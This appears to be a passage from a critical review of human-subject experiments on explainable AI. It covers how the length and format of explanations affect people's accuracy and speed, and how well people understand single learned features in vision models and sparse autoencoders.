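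The added concepts may also be harder to see. One of the 32-concept lists includes wall, sky and floor, which are large and easy to recognise, but also bucket, pedestal, spotlight and "trade name". Recall could fall because people got tired of ticking concepts or because the added ones were harder to find. Ramaswamy and colleagues report one average for each group, which doesn't distinguish these causes. Comparing recall for the same eight concepts in all three groups would distinguish them.

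A reviewer doesn't necessarily learn more about the classifier from seeing more concepts, either. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same classifier with two different sets of labelled images. With one set, the top concepts for "bedroom" were bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind. With the other, they were bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes, so only bed appeared in both lists. The concepts after the first therefore partly reflect which images the researchers used. Many of the images labelled as bedrooms in the second set show a person or animal on a bed and little of the room.

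### Is 32 an upper bound?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, and describe this as an upper bound beyond which explanations become much less useful in practice. Their experiment doesn't support a bound at that number, because nobody completed the task with more than 32 concepts. Within the range they tested, recall didn't fall faster near 32. It fell by about 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts and by about 4 between 16 and 32. If falling recall is the sign of overload, most of the overload had appeared by 16 concepts.

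Predictive accuracy gives even less reason to stop at 32, since it stayed almost level. But the groups were small and individual scores varied widely, so this doesn't prove that length is harmless. The gap in accuracy between 8 and 32 concepts is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −10 to +12, so the data are compatible with a moderate loss or a moderate gain. The gap in recall is clearer, at about 15 points, but its interval runs from about 2 to 28. Both intervals assume that the reported standard deviations describe differences between participants. The session was also easier in one respect for people with 32 concepts, who saw five images instead of ten because the researchers found the full set too long and overwhelming with so many concepts.

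The study also held constant the main advantage of a longer list, which is that a formula with more concepts generally agrees with the classifier more often. Participants saw only photographs for which the formula and the classifier agreed, provided that every concept was ticked correctly. The experiment left this advantage out because it was about how people use explanations, but a recommendation about how long explanations should be has to take it into account.

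The rest of the case for 32 comes from stated preference. After the task, participants saw charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the classifier, and chose the one they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, with 33 per cent. Another 28 per cent chose 8, 21 per cent chose 32 and 6 per cent chose 64, which leaves about 12 per cent for 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that 82 per cent wanted 8, 16 or 32. It is equally true that 73 per cent wanted 16 or fewer. Some participants liked shorter lists, while others weighed each increase in length against the gain in correctness, so a different chart would probably have produced different preferences. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults might accept more complexity than lay users.

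Thirty-two is better understood as a sensible design choice for lay people who must check every item by eye. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on a method for producing such explanations, treats such numbers as a more general limit. It states that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32, and uses 16 in its main experiments. *UFO* finds a trade-off between how understandable an explanation is and how closely it matches the model. But the number of concepts stays the same throughout, so the trade-off comes from other choices, such as whether a concept is marked as present or given a probability.

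### Experiments since 2024

No one seems to have repeated either study with longer lists. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) say that research on tabular data still needs to measure how an explanation's size affects people's performance and response time. Most recent experiments use short lists. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave people a bar chart of the four most influential features to help them judge whether a case was a risk. The 130 participants in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) compared explanations of a meeting schedule, and one group chose between an explanation with two people's preferences and one with three.

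The most informative recent comparison is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). A concept bottleneck model first decides which named concepts are present, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Bogani and colleagues limited theirs to six concepts to reduce the load on participants, citing Ramaswamy and colleagues. In their first study, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were fraudulent. The model was wrong about two of the ten. Some participants saw only the model's answer, while others also saw six boxes, coloured to show whether the model had detected concepts such as "time pressure" or "reply request".

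On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. In the apartment experiment, by contrast, showing people more of the model made its errors harder to correct. The difference between the two email groups was only just significant (*p* = 0.047), and their overall accuracy was similar, at 83 and 81 per cent. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that extra information about a model generally hides its mistakes.

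The difference may be due to the kind of information shown. The apartment model had correct facts about each apartment but combined them badly, and its weights drew attention to the arithmetic. When a box is labeled "time pressure", the reader can check the label by rereading the email. If the model has detected something that isn't there, the reader has a specific reason to distrust its answer. This explanation is a conjecture, since Bogani and colleagues did not compare six concepts with a longer list or with a list of weights. Across this study and a second one, in which people identified sparrows, they found that concepts improved decisions only under certain conditions, including that the task seemed difficult and the concepts were easy to identify.

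The best number of features may also depend on how much time a reviewer has. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses simulated users to compare explanations that use few features with explanations that match the model more closely. The two types were equally good for predicting the model's output when the simulated users had no time pressure, but the shorter explanations were better when they did. The closer-matching explanations were best for finding features that a model is not supposed to use. Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but the last result fits the concern that showing only some features can hide what a safety reviewer needs.

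The longest list any experiment has shown participants seems to be 70 concepts, in *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026). Participants looked at the concepts a model had used for an image and judged whether its answer was correct. The number of concepts varied between images, with 20 in one example and 54 in another. The study was designed to test a score for the quality of explanations, so it doesn't show how much harder the task is with 70 concepts than with 20.

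The score combines the share of concepts that are inactive, the accuracy of the model's answers and the share of listed concepts that are in the image. The first part rewards short lists. Panousis and Marcos report that the combined score followed people's trust more closely than any of its parts did. This suggests that length is only part of what people respond to, although trust is only a stated judgement.

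Even 70 concepts is less than a quarter of the nearly 300 learned features that can be active on a single token in Claude 3 Sonnet. The people in these experiments also had an easier task than a reviewer of learned features, because every item on their lists was an ordinary thing with a familiar name.

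## Experiments that vary the presentation

An explanation can present the same features as a column of weights, a set of rules, a bar chart or a paragraph of text, either all at once or a few at a time. If some presentations are easier to use, designers could improve an explanation without leaving anything out. Experiments find that presentation affects how long people take and how they feel about the explanation much more than how often they get the answer right.

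### Checking a recommendation against rules

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested explanations written as rule sets, in which each line gives a condition and what follows from it. Participants read a few facts about an alien, a set of rules describing its tastes in food, and a recommended meal. They then judged whether the recommendation agreed with the rules, a task called verification. In a parallel version, the aliens had symptoms and the system recommended medicines. Because the aliens were invented, participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. An on-screen dictionary gave the food categories, for example listing bagels, rice and pasta as grains. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to imitate the output of a machine learning system, so the results are about how people read explanations, not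 about any particular model.

The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 for each of six experiments. They ran three experiments about meals and the same three about medicines. The first varied the size of the rule set (2, 6 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output). The second varied the number of chunks from one to five, where a chunk is a combination of conditions that the rules treat as one idea. The third varied how many times the same condition appeared.

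Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran similar experiments with 900 people and added two tasks. In the simulation task, participants chose a meal or medicine that fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien affected the correctness of the recommendation.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer. Each range covers the two versions, meals and medicines.

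| Change to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more chunk | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| Chunks spelled out instead of named | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
| One more appearance of a condition | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |

Adding chunks slowed people the most. In the second study, going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two versions (the meals version according to the paper's text, but the medicines version according to its table). Repeating conditions made no significant difference in that study. Lage and colleagues point out that developers of rule sets have worked hard to avoid such repetition,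 and suggest that developers pay more attention to length and to how they introduce new concepts.

Accuracy hardly changed. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any change to the rules. In the earlier study, accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer. In the medicine version, it also rose slightly with the number of chunks, perhaps because harder material made people think more carefully. But accuracy had little room to vary in either study, because the instructions put accuracy before speed and the researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions, about a quarter of the first sample and well over half of the second. In a pilot, Lage and colleagues found that people made many more mistakes when they had to hurry. A reviewer with a deadline might therefore make more errors with explanations that take longer to work through.

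The type of question mattered more than most changes to the rules. In the experiment on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. A reviewer asks a counterfactual question when they wonder whether a small change to an applicant's file would reverse a decision.

### Naming a chunk or spelling it out

Both teams expected giving a chunk its own name to save time. The two rule sets below mean the same thing. The chunk "windy" comes from Narayanan and colleagues, and the rest is invented.

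| Chunk named | Chunk spelled out |
|---|---|
| checking the news or coughing → windy | |
| weekend and windy → fruit and grains | weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit and grains |
| raining and windy → vegetables or dairy | raining and (checking the news or coughing) → vegetables or dairy |

Suppose it is the weekend, the alien is coughing, and the system recommends apples and rice. With the named chunk, the reader finds "coughing" in the first line and learns that it counts as "windy". They then have to search the other lines for "windy", pick the one that also mentions the weekend, and check that apples and rice are a fruit and a grain. With the chunk spelled out, the reader finds "weekend" and "coughing" in the same line and can go straight to checking the foods.

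Readers were 8 to 15 seconds faster with the spelled-out version in both studies, partly because each named chunk needs a line to define it. The experiments used three chunks on average. At the time per line shown in the table, three more lines would account for most of the gap in the first study but less than half of it in the second. Readers also couldn't skip the definitions, because they needed every chunk to get the answer.

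Despite this result, names may still help when they are familiar or reused often. "Windy" is an arbitrary name for an alien that coughs or checks the news, so readers had to learn the connection during the experiment. A chunk in Cowan's sense depends on strong associations, which a familiar name would already have. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recognisable names for intermediate steps sometimes made simulation faster, and they suggest testing familiarity directly. Each name also appeared only twice in their rules after its definition. If a name replaced a long condition in 50 rules, the reader would learn it once and save time on every later rule.

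### Several rankings of one model

The order of a list of features affects which ones people look at. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied the usual way of ranking features. Popular software gives each feature a score for every prediction, showing how far it raised or lowered the result. It then ignores the signs, averages each feature's scores over all the data, and lists the features from highest average to lowest. All ten developers in preliminary interviews used such rankings somewhere in their work.

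An average can hide a feature that matters greatly to a few people. Suppose that in a lending model, income raises the score by 0.4 for half of the applicants and lowers it by 0.4 for the other half. An unpaid tax bill lowers the score by 5 for one applicant in fifty and has no effect on the rest. Three ways of summarising the scores give different rankings:

| Summary of the scores | Income | Unpaid tax bill |
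|---|---|---|
| Average size | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Range, from lowest to highest | 0.8 | 5 |
| Typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile | 0.8 | 0 |

The tax bill ranks first only when features are ranked by their full range. Okeson and colleagues found that rankings also differed by measure in a model that uses old US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average size but second by range, because a few people had extreme values. Capital gain ranked third by average size but was among the three most influential features for only 20 per cent of people. Hours worked per week had a smaller average but was in the top three for 34 per cent.

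Seven of the ten developers then took part in the main study, an interview of about an hour. Each examined either the income model or a model of the risk of death. They first saw the usual ranking and described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist and how they would look for faults. They then repeated these tasks with four rankings: the three kinds above and one based on how often a feature was in the top three.

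Seeing more of the model's behaviour made the developers less sure of their answers. One was confused about which ranking to trust, and another was less certain how important each feature was. Most had focused on three to five features when they had only the usual ranking. When they had four rankings, five of the seven developers looked for features whose rank changed and treated the disagreement between rankings as a clue to a possible fault. One noticed a group of patients with implausibly low diastolic blood pressure, below 20, which probably came from missing or mistyped values.

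Both stages also included charts with every individual score, so a careful reader could have seen most of this from the start, but the extra rankings made it noticeable. Comparing the rankings took time, and developers doubted that they would use them under normal work pressure.

Okeson and colleagues hoped to make people doubt the simple ranking, and more doubt was probably justified. But the study did not measure whether anyone's understanding became more accurate. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so some later discoveries may have come from spending longer with the model. The study compared orderings only through interviews. No controlled experiment seems to have shown different groups the same features in different orders, or varied the cut-off for leaving features off a list.

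### Detail on request

A designer can also show a summary first and let the user ask for more, an approach called progressive disclosure. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) argues for it partly because people normally explain things when asked. For a system that makes predictions from text, it proposes starting with a result for the whole document and adding detail each time the user asks for it. Some people in its research had wanted only the major factors, and they could stop there. *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools* (2024) makes a similar recommendation based on a study of non-native English speakers, who wanted both a quick score for judging a suggested sentence and detailed information for understanding it.

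There is less evidence that this improves understanding. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites research in which simplified feedback at the start helped users form rules of thumb about a system. It also cites a study suggesting that people understand a system more accurately when a general explanation comes before the detailed ones. Both results concern the order in which people see information, so they don't show that letting users choose whether to see the detail works as well as giving it to everyone.

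People who need the detail may not ask for it. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) tried to get a group of users to engage more with the explanations in a teaching program. The program briefly stopped them from closing a hint, so they could only open the explanation. If they closed the explanation within 27 seconds, the median time that more attentive users had spent on it, a message asked them to confirm. In a pilot, showing the hint and the explanation together had confused people, because they looked at the explanation first.

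Differences in how users respond to explanations may also depend on whether they have to open the explanations themselves. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes two earlier studies of music recommendations that measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the first, users had to open the explanations, which raised the confidence of people with a low need for cognition and lowered that of people with a high one. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived them. The second study's researchers suggested visibility as a possible reason for the difference, but no single experiment varied only visibility.

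### Building an explanation up in steps

An explanation can also start with a simple account and add detail as a series of corrections. Suppose a model's price estimate rises by $200,000 per bathroom in all apartments, but by $1,000 per square foot in small ones and $1,300 in large ones. Separate lists for small and large apartments would contain four numbers. An incremental explanation would give the list for small apartments, then add $300 per square foot for large ones. This takes three numbers and shows the only difference between the two lists.

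*Incremental XAI* (2024) compared incremental explanations with separate ones for each part of the data. In interviews, participants said the incremental version was easier to remember, had fewer numbers and linked the parts clearly. One found it logical but slower, because of the extra sums. Another expected it to give more accurate values. The paper notes that this is not necessarily true and attributes the belief to a halo effect, in which people assume that something pleasant to use is also correct.

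### Rules, charts and text

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent comparison of formats. Its 213 participants were asked to adjust a simulated egg cooker to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. The cooker had six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An optimisation program recommended values that were close but wrong, and participants had five attempts to correct them.

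Each participant cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation. Seventy-one people got the explanation as a list of rules, another 71 as a bar chart and the rest as a short text. All three formats showed which settings to change and which to leave alone.

People cooked 29 per cent of the eggs perfectly without an explanation and 54 per cent with one. With an explanation, they also needed fewer attempts, rated their understanding higher and reported slightly less mental demand, although their overall workload score did not change significantly. The three formats did not differ significantly in success (*p* = 0.47), attempts, understanding or trust.

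"About equally helpful" is a fair description, but the study could have missed a moderate difference. With 71 people in each group and the reported spread in success, the margin of error on the gap between two formats is about 10 percentage points either way.

The gain from having an explanation is less certain than it looks, because the eggs without one always came first and participants may have improved with practice, although the researchers varied the eggs to prevent this. The explanations also revealed much of the answer. For an ostrich egg, the recommended yolk-to-white ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7, on a slider that ran from 0.4 to 1, and the right value was 0.7. Someone could follow that advice without understanding anything about the optimisation program. Any format that displays such a range clearly should work, which may be why the formats performed alike.

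### More detail for clinicians

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, increased the amount of detail instead of changing its form. Twenty-eight clinicians, about 60 per cent of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They went through five stages of ten images each:

1. No AI advice.
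2. The AI's diagnosis.
3. The diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options.
4. The same information with the suspected tumour marked on the image.
5. The same information with areas of high and low confidence marked separately.

None of the added detail significantly changed how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task, compared with receiving the diagnosis alone. Stress was higher at every later stage, but the increase was significant only when the tumour's location first appeared (0.39 points on a five-point scale, *p* = 0.015). With six such comparisons, one result at that level is weak evidence. The clinicians also all went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or growing familiarity could have affected the ratings.

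In their discussion, Rezaeian and colleagues describe the most detailed stage as more demanding, but their estimate for that stage is slightly below the one for the diagnosis alone. They also report in the abstract that high AI confidence substantially increased trust, but the measured increase was 0.10 points and not significant. Their finding that clinicians trusted the AI less and took longer when it showed low confidence is better supported. They analysed diagnostic accuracy by the AI's confidence and not by the amount of detail, so their results don't show whether the extra detail improved diagnoses.

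### Loan decisions and willingness to think

The main experiment by Cau and Spano had 288 participants, most with little experience of lending. Each decided on eight loan applications, after eight practice ones with feedback. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence and general accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information with an explanation:

- three similar past applications
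- a bar chart of how much each feature counted for or against the loan
- an if-then rule
- three altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's answer, called counterfactuals.

The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications, more often than its stated accuracy of 83 per cent implied.

Cau and Spano predicted that the bar chart would lead to the most accurate decisions, but its advantage did not meet their strict significance threshold of 0.01 (*p* = 0.035). Counterfactuals came slightly closer to the threshold but also missed it (*p* = 0.015). An exploratory analysis that also considered whether the AI was right found a clearer benefit for counterfactuals. Going by the paper's description of its figures, nearly all of that benefit was on applications that the AI got wrong. Counterfactuals may therefore help people detect the AI's errors, but the analysis was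 unplanned, so the result needs repeating.

Participants rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than the bar chart, even though counterfactuals helped them most. If they had chosen the format themselves, they might have rejected counterfactuals.

Willingness to think hard made no detectable difference. Cau and Spano measured this trait, known as need for cognition, with a six-question test and split participants at the median. The two halves were about equally accurate when they had explanations (*p* = 0.78) and found the task about equally difficult (*p* = 0.47). Both relied most on the applicant's details, then on the explanation, and least on the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other research has found differences when the interface made people do more, for example by requiring their own decision first, whereas this experiment just showed everyone the explanation.

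### Why the results seem to conflict

Narayanan and colleagues found a large effect of layout, while Chakraborty and colleagues found none. Much of this conflict comes from what they measured. In Narayanan's experiment, the layout of the alien rules changed response time but had little effect on accuracy. Chakraborty's egg experiment counted successes and attempts but did not measure time, so it could have missed a difference in reading speed between rules, charts and text.

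Differences between the tasks explain why more information sometimes felt like less work. Participants in the egg experiment had to search for good settings, and they could use the explanation to decide where to look. Extra rules about aliens only gave people more to read before they could answer. The clinicians could already make a diagnosis from the image, which may be why additional detail neither helped nor burdened them much.

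More detail has also had opposite effects on confidence. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which primary care physicians diagnosed balance disorders with either a fuller or a shorter explanation. According to Lage and colleagues, the fuller one increased trust but led physicians to rely on the system too much, while short or absent explanations reduced both. The developers who compared four rankings became less confident. The audiences differed, but so did the content of the explanations. The physicians' fuller explanation showed more of the inputs associated with the diagnosis, which could look like more support for it, whereas the developers' extra rankings contradicted one another.

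None of these experiments gave the same explanation to developers and to the people who use a model's advice at work, so the effect of audience remains uncertain. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that the two groups need different explanations. A developer checking a model may want to see that kidney function added 0.15 to a recommended dose, whereas a nurse needs to know why the dose makes clinical sense. They base this on theory and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They did not test whether either group made better decisions.

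In these studies, how easy or clear people found an explanation was a poor guide to how well they understood it, though the two sometimes agreed. People rated the alien rules as easier when they could answer faster, but Lage and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk workers also earn more per hour when they finish sooner. The developers felt worse about their understanding just as they began to notice real problems in the data. A designer who chose the explanation users called clearer would probably have kept the single ranking and dropped the counterfactuals.

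## Experiments on whether people understand a single learned feature

Participants in the experiments on list length already knew what items such as "bathrooms" or "sofa" meant. With a learned feature, the reviewer first has to work out what it responds to, and a mistake there affects everything they then do with the list. Suppose one feature pushes a classifier towards "bedroom", and the reviewer thinks it responds to beds when it responds to patterned fabric. They can add up the weights correctly and still not foresee that the classifier will label a carpet shop a bedroom. A shorter list or a better layout won't correct that mistake, so what people can learn from a large set of features depends on how well they understand each feature in it.

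Most experiments on single features use image models. The earlier ones tested units taken directly from the network, without a sparse autoencoder, and used models that are now old.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

The usual test comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). It used Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Each unit tested was a "feature map", which records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

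In the basic version, the participant sees nine images on one side of the screen that strongly activate the unit and nine on the other side that hardly activate it. Between them are two new photographs, one that activates the unit very strongly and one that hardly does. The participant tries to pick the one that strongly activates the unit. Guessing would be right half the time.

Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic images help people understand what a unit in a neural network responds to. A program creates each image by adjusting it until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. Researchers had relied on these images to study networks, although critics suspected that the most attractive examples were unrepresentative. In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs,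 which the team had included only as a baseline. Without reference images, they were close to chance. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew this kind of network (*p* = 0.44). Accuracy was lower with a single reference image than with several, at 73 per cent for a photograph and 65 per cent for a synthetic image. Units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret were slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, but not significantly. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed moderate effects of expertise or selection.

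### Larger models and harder questions

A larger network has more units, so it might have a separate unit for each pattern and be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine image models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled images and others on 400 million captioned images.

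More than 1,900 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, about 76,000 of which passed every quality check. Thirty people judged each unit. With photographs as references, they were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Most of the differences between models were not significant, and people did slightly worse on the two newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Models that classified images more accurately were no easier to understand, nor were models whose mistakes resembled human ones.

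A score of 80 per cent also overstates how well people understood the units. One of the two photographs was among those that activated the unit most strongly in the whole dataset, and the other was among those that activated it most weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme photographs but the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply when the photographs came from around the 99th percentile, which is still a strong activation. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to chance. The units that people found easiest in the original test didn't reliably stay easy.

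The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing when most strongly activated and to something else when less strongly activated. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate group of very strong activations and found a single smooth distribution instead. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit's meaning could change gradually.

### Passing the test by elimination

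People can pass this test by elimination. If the images that hardly activate a unit include several ears of corn, and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They took two of the models that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested and replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These should reveal almost nothing about the unit, yet people still beat chance:

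| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the control | 62 | 46 |
| Accuracy without useful images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95 per cent interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Accuracy in the original test | 83% | 80% |
| Gain from useful images | 23 points | 26 points |

Participants in Borowski's experiment who saw no reference images scored near chance, so the weakly activating images probably provided most of the help. The help also varied between models. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original test, but ViT-B/32 has the higher score once each model's baseline is subtracted.

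This reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Test designers often divide the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible, because a score that starts at 60 per cent has less room to rise. On that measure the two models are nearly equal, with ResNet-50 at 23/40, or 57.5 per cent, and ViT-B/32 at 26.4/46.4, or 56.9 per cent. The control is a good reason to distrust small differences between models in this test, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

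Another remedy is to make the wrong answer harder to rule out. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for writing feature labels, people read a label and chose which of two texts activated the feature. The wrong text was similar in meaning to the right one, so knowing the general subject wasn't enough to choose correctly.

### Clicking and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the pair of photographs with the clicking and naming tasks described earlier. In the instructions, they warned participants that a feature might be unrelated to the main object in the picture.

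All six models compared were vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, meaning they learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's final representation of the image, with 38 features active per patch.

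To test comparable features in each model, Colin and colleagues chose 559 photographs covering a wide range of subjects. For each photograph and model, they tested the three features that contributed most to the classification, giving 1,677 clicking trials per model. Many features came up more than once, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. They left out features active on more than a tenth of all patches. For the naming task, they used about 300 features per model, with equal numbers from each tenth of the clicking scores.

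About 440 people were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The 377 who passed the practice and attention checks were kept, and they gave about 13,400 responses. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report that 228 people did the clicking task, about 40 for each model.

### How the clicking score works

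The heat map gives each pixel of the new photograph a value for how strongly the feature fires there. The score compares the clicked pixel with the average pixel:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here *p* is the percentile of the clicked pixel, written as a number from 0 to 1, and *p*<sub>μ</sub> is the percentile of the heat map's mean value. The coolest pixel scores 0, a pixel of average heat scores 0.5 and the hottest scores 1.

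Suppose the mean lies at percentile 0.6, so that 60 per cent of the pixels are cooler than average. A click at percentile 0.9 scores

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.9 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 0.875,$$

and a click at percentile 0.3 scores

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{0.6 - 0.3}{0.6} = 0.25 .$$

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level. An earlier version of their paper also gave it as the average score for clicking at random, but that is true only when the mean lies at percentile 0.5. In general, random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5*p*<sub>μ</sub>, which is 0.45 in this example. When a feature fires in one small spot, most pixels are cooler than average, so the mean lies at a high percentile. If it lies at percentile 0.8, random clicks average only 0.35. The score is therefore biased slightly against concentrated features compared with spread-out ones.

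Despite the warning in the instructions, people may also have a shortcut in this test, which is to always click on the most prominent object. This works well whenever the feature fires there. Running the test with uninformative reference images, like the control for the older test, would show how much this shortcut helps.

### How the six models compared

Colin and colleagues measured the plausibility of people's descriptions and the agreement between them. Plausibility is the description's similarity to the crops from the nine example photographs, measured with a version of CLIP. In practice it ranges from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of a different feature average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table multiplies clicking scores by 100 and gives medians for everything except confidence, which is an average.

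| Model | Clicking | Clicking, second type of heat map | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

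People understood many of the features reasonably well. For every model, the median click was well above chance, and the typical description fitted its feature better than a description of another feature would.

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable, and suggest that they may succeed partly by using "superhuman" features that people can't easily understand.

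The size of the gap depends on how the heat maps are made. A heat map is an estimate of where a feature fires, so Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using maps from a different method. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from about 6 points to less than 2, and both of those models moved ahead of the smaller supervised model. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained clearly behind. The evidence for features that are harder to understand is therefore much stronger for DINOv2 and SigLIP than for foundation models in general.

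Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that go with understandable features. The best predictor was locality, or how far a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the image. They measure it with

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert_1 / \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where **h** is the list of heat values for the *n* pixels, ‖**h**‖₁ is their sum and ‖**h**‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a map of only four pixels, *H* is 1 if all the heat is on one pixel, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally and 0 if all four do. Across the six models, the rank correlation between locality and the clicking score was 0.91, and the correlation with plausibility was 0.99. A compact patch of heat presumably gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse one leaves them guessing what the warm regions have in common.

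Features were also easier to understand in models that group things as people do at a broad level, for instance by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Whether a model agreed with people about finer distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, had no detectable effect.

Colin and colleagues report more than two dozen of these comparisons, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. Each comparison also has only six data points, one per model, which is too few to show that a relationship is absent. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing an image into objects was −0.77 (*p* = 0.07), which could be a real trade-off, although Colin and colleagues describe understandability as unrelated to performance.

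The locality result also appears to conflict with earlier data from Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how easily people understood it. They compared individual units instead of whole models, and their participants only had to choose between two photographs, so it didn't matter where in the photograph the unit fired. Both results could be correct, but then locality would matter mainly for tasks in which people have to find or describe a particular region.

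### Confidence and understanding

In the naming task, people were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, but their descriptions of those features agreed the least. DINOv2 also had the lowest clicking score. This pattern fits features that suggest an obvious answer to each person but different answers to different people. It matters because some researchers have treated DINOv2 as a model of interpretable representations.

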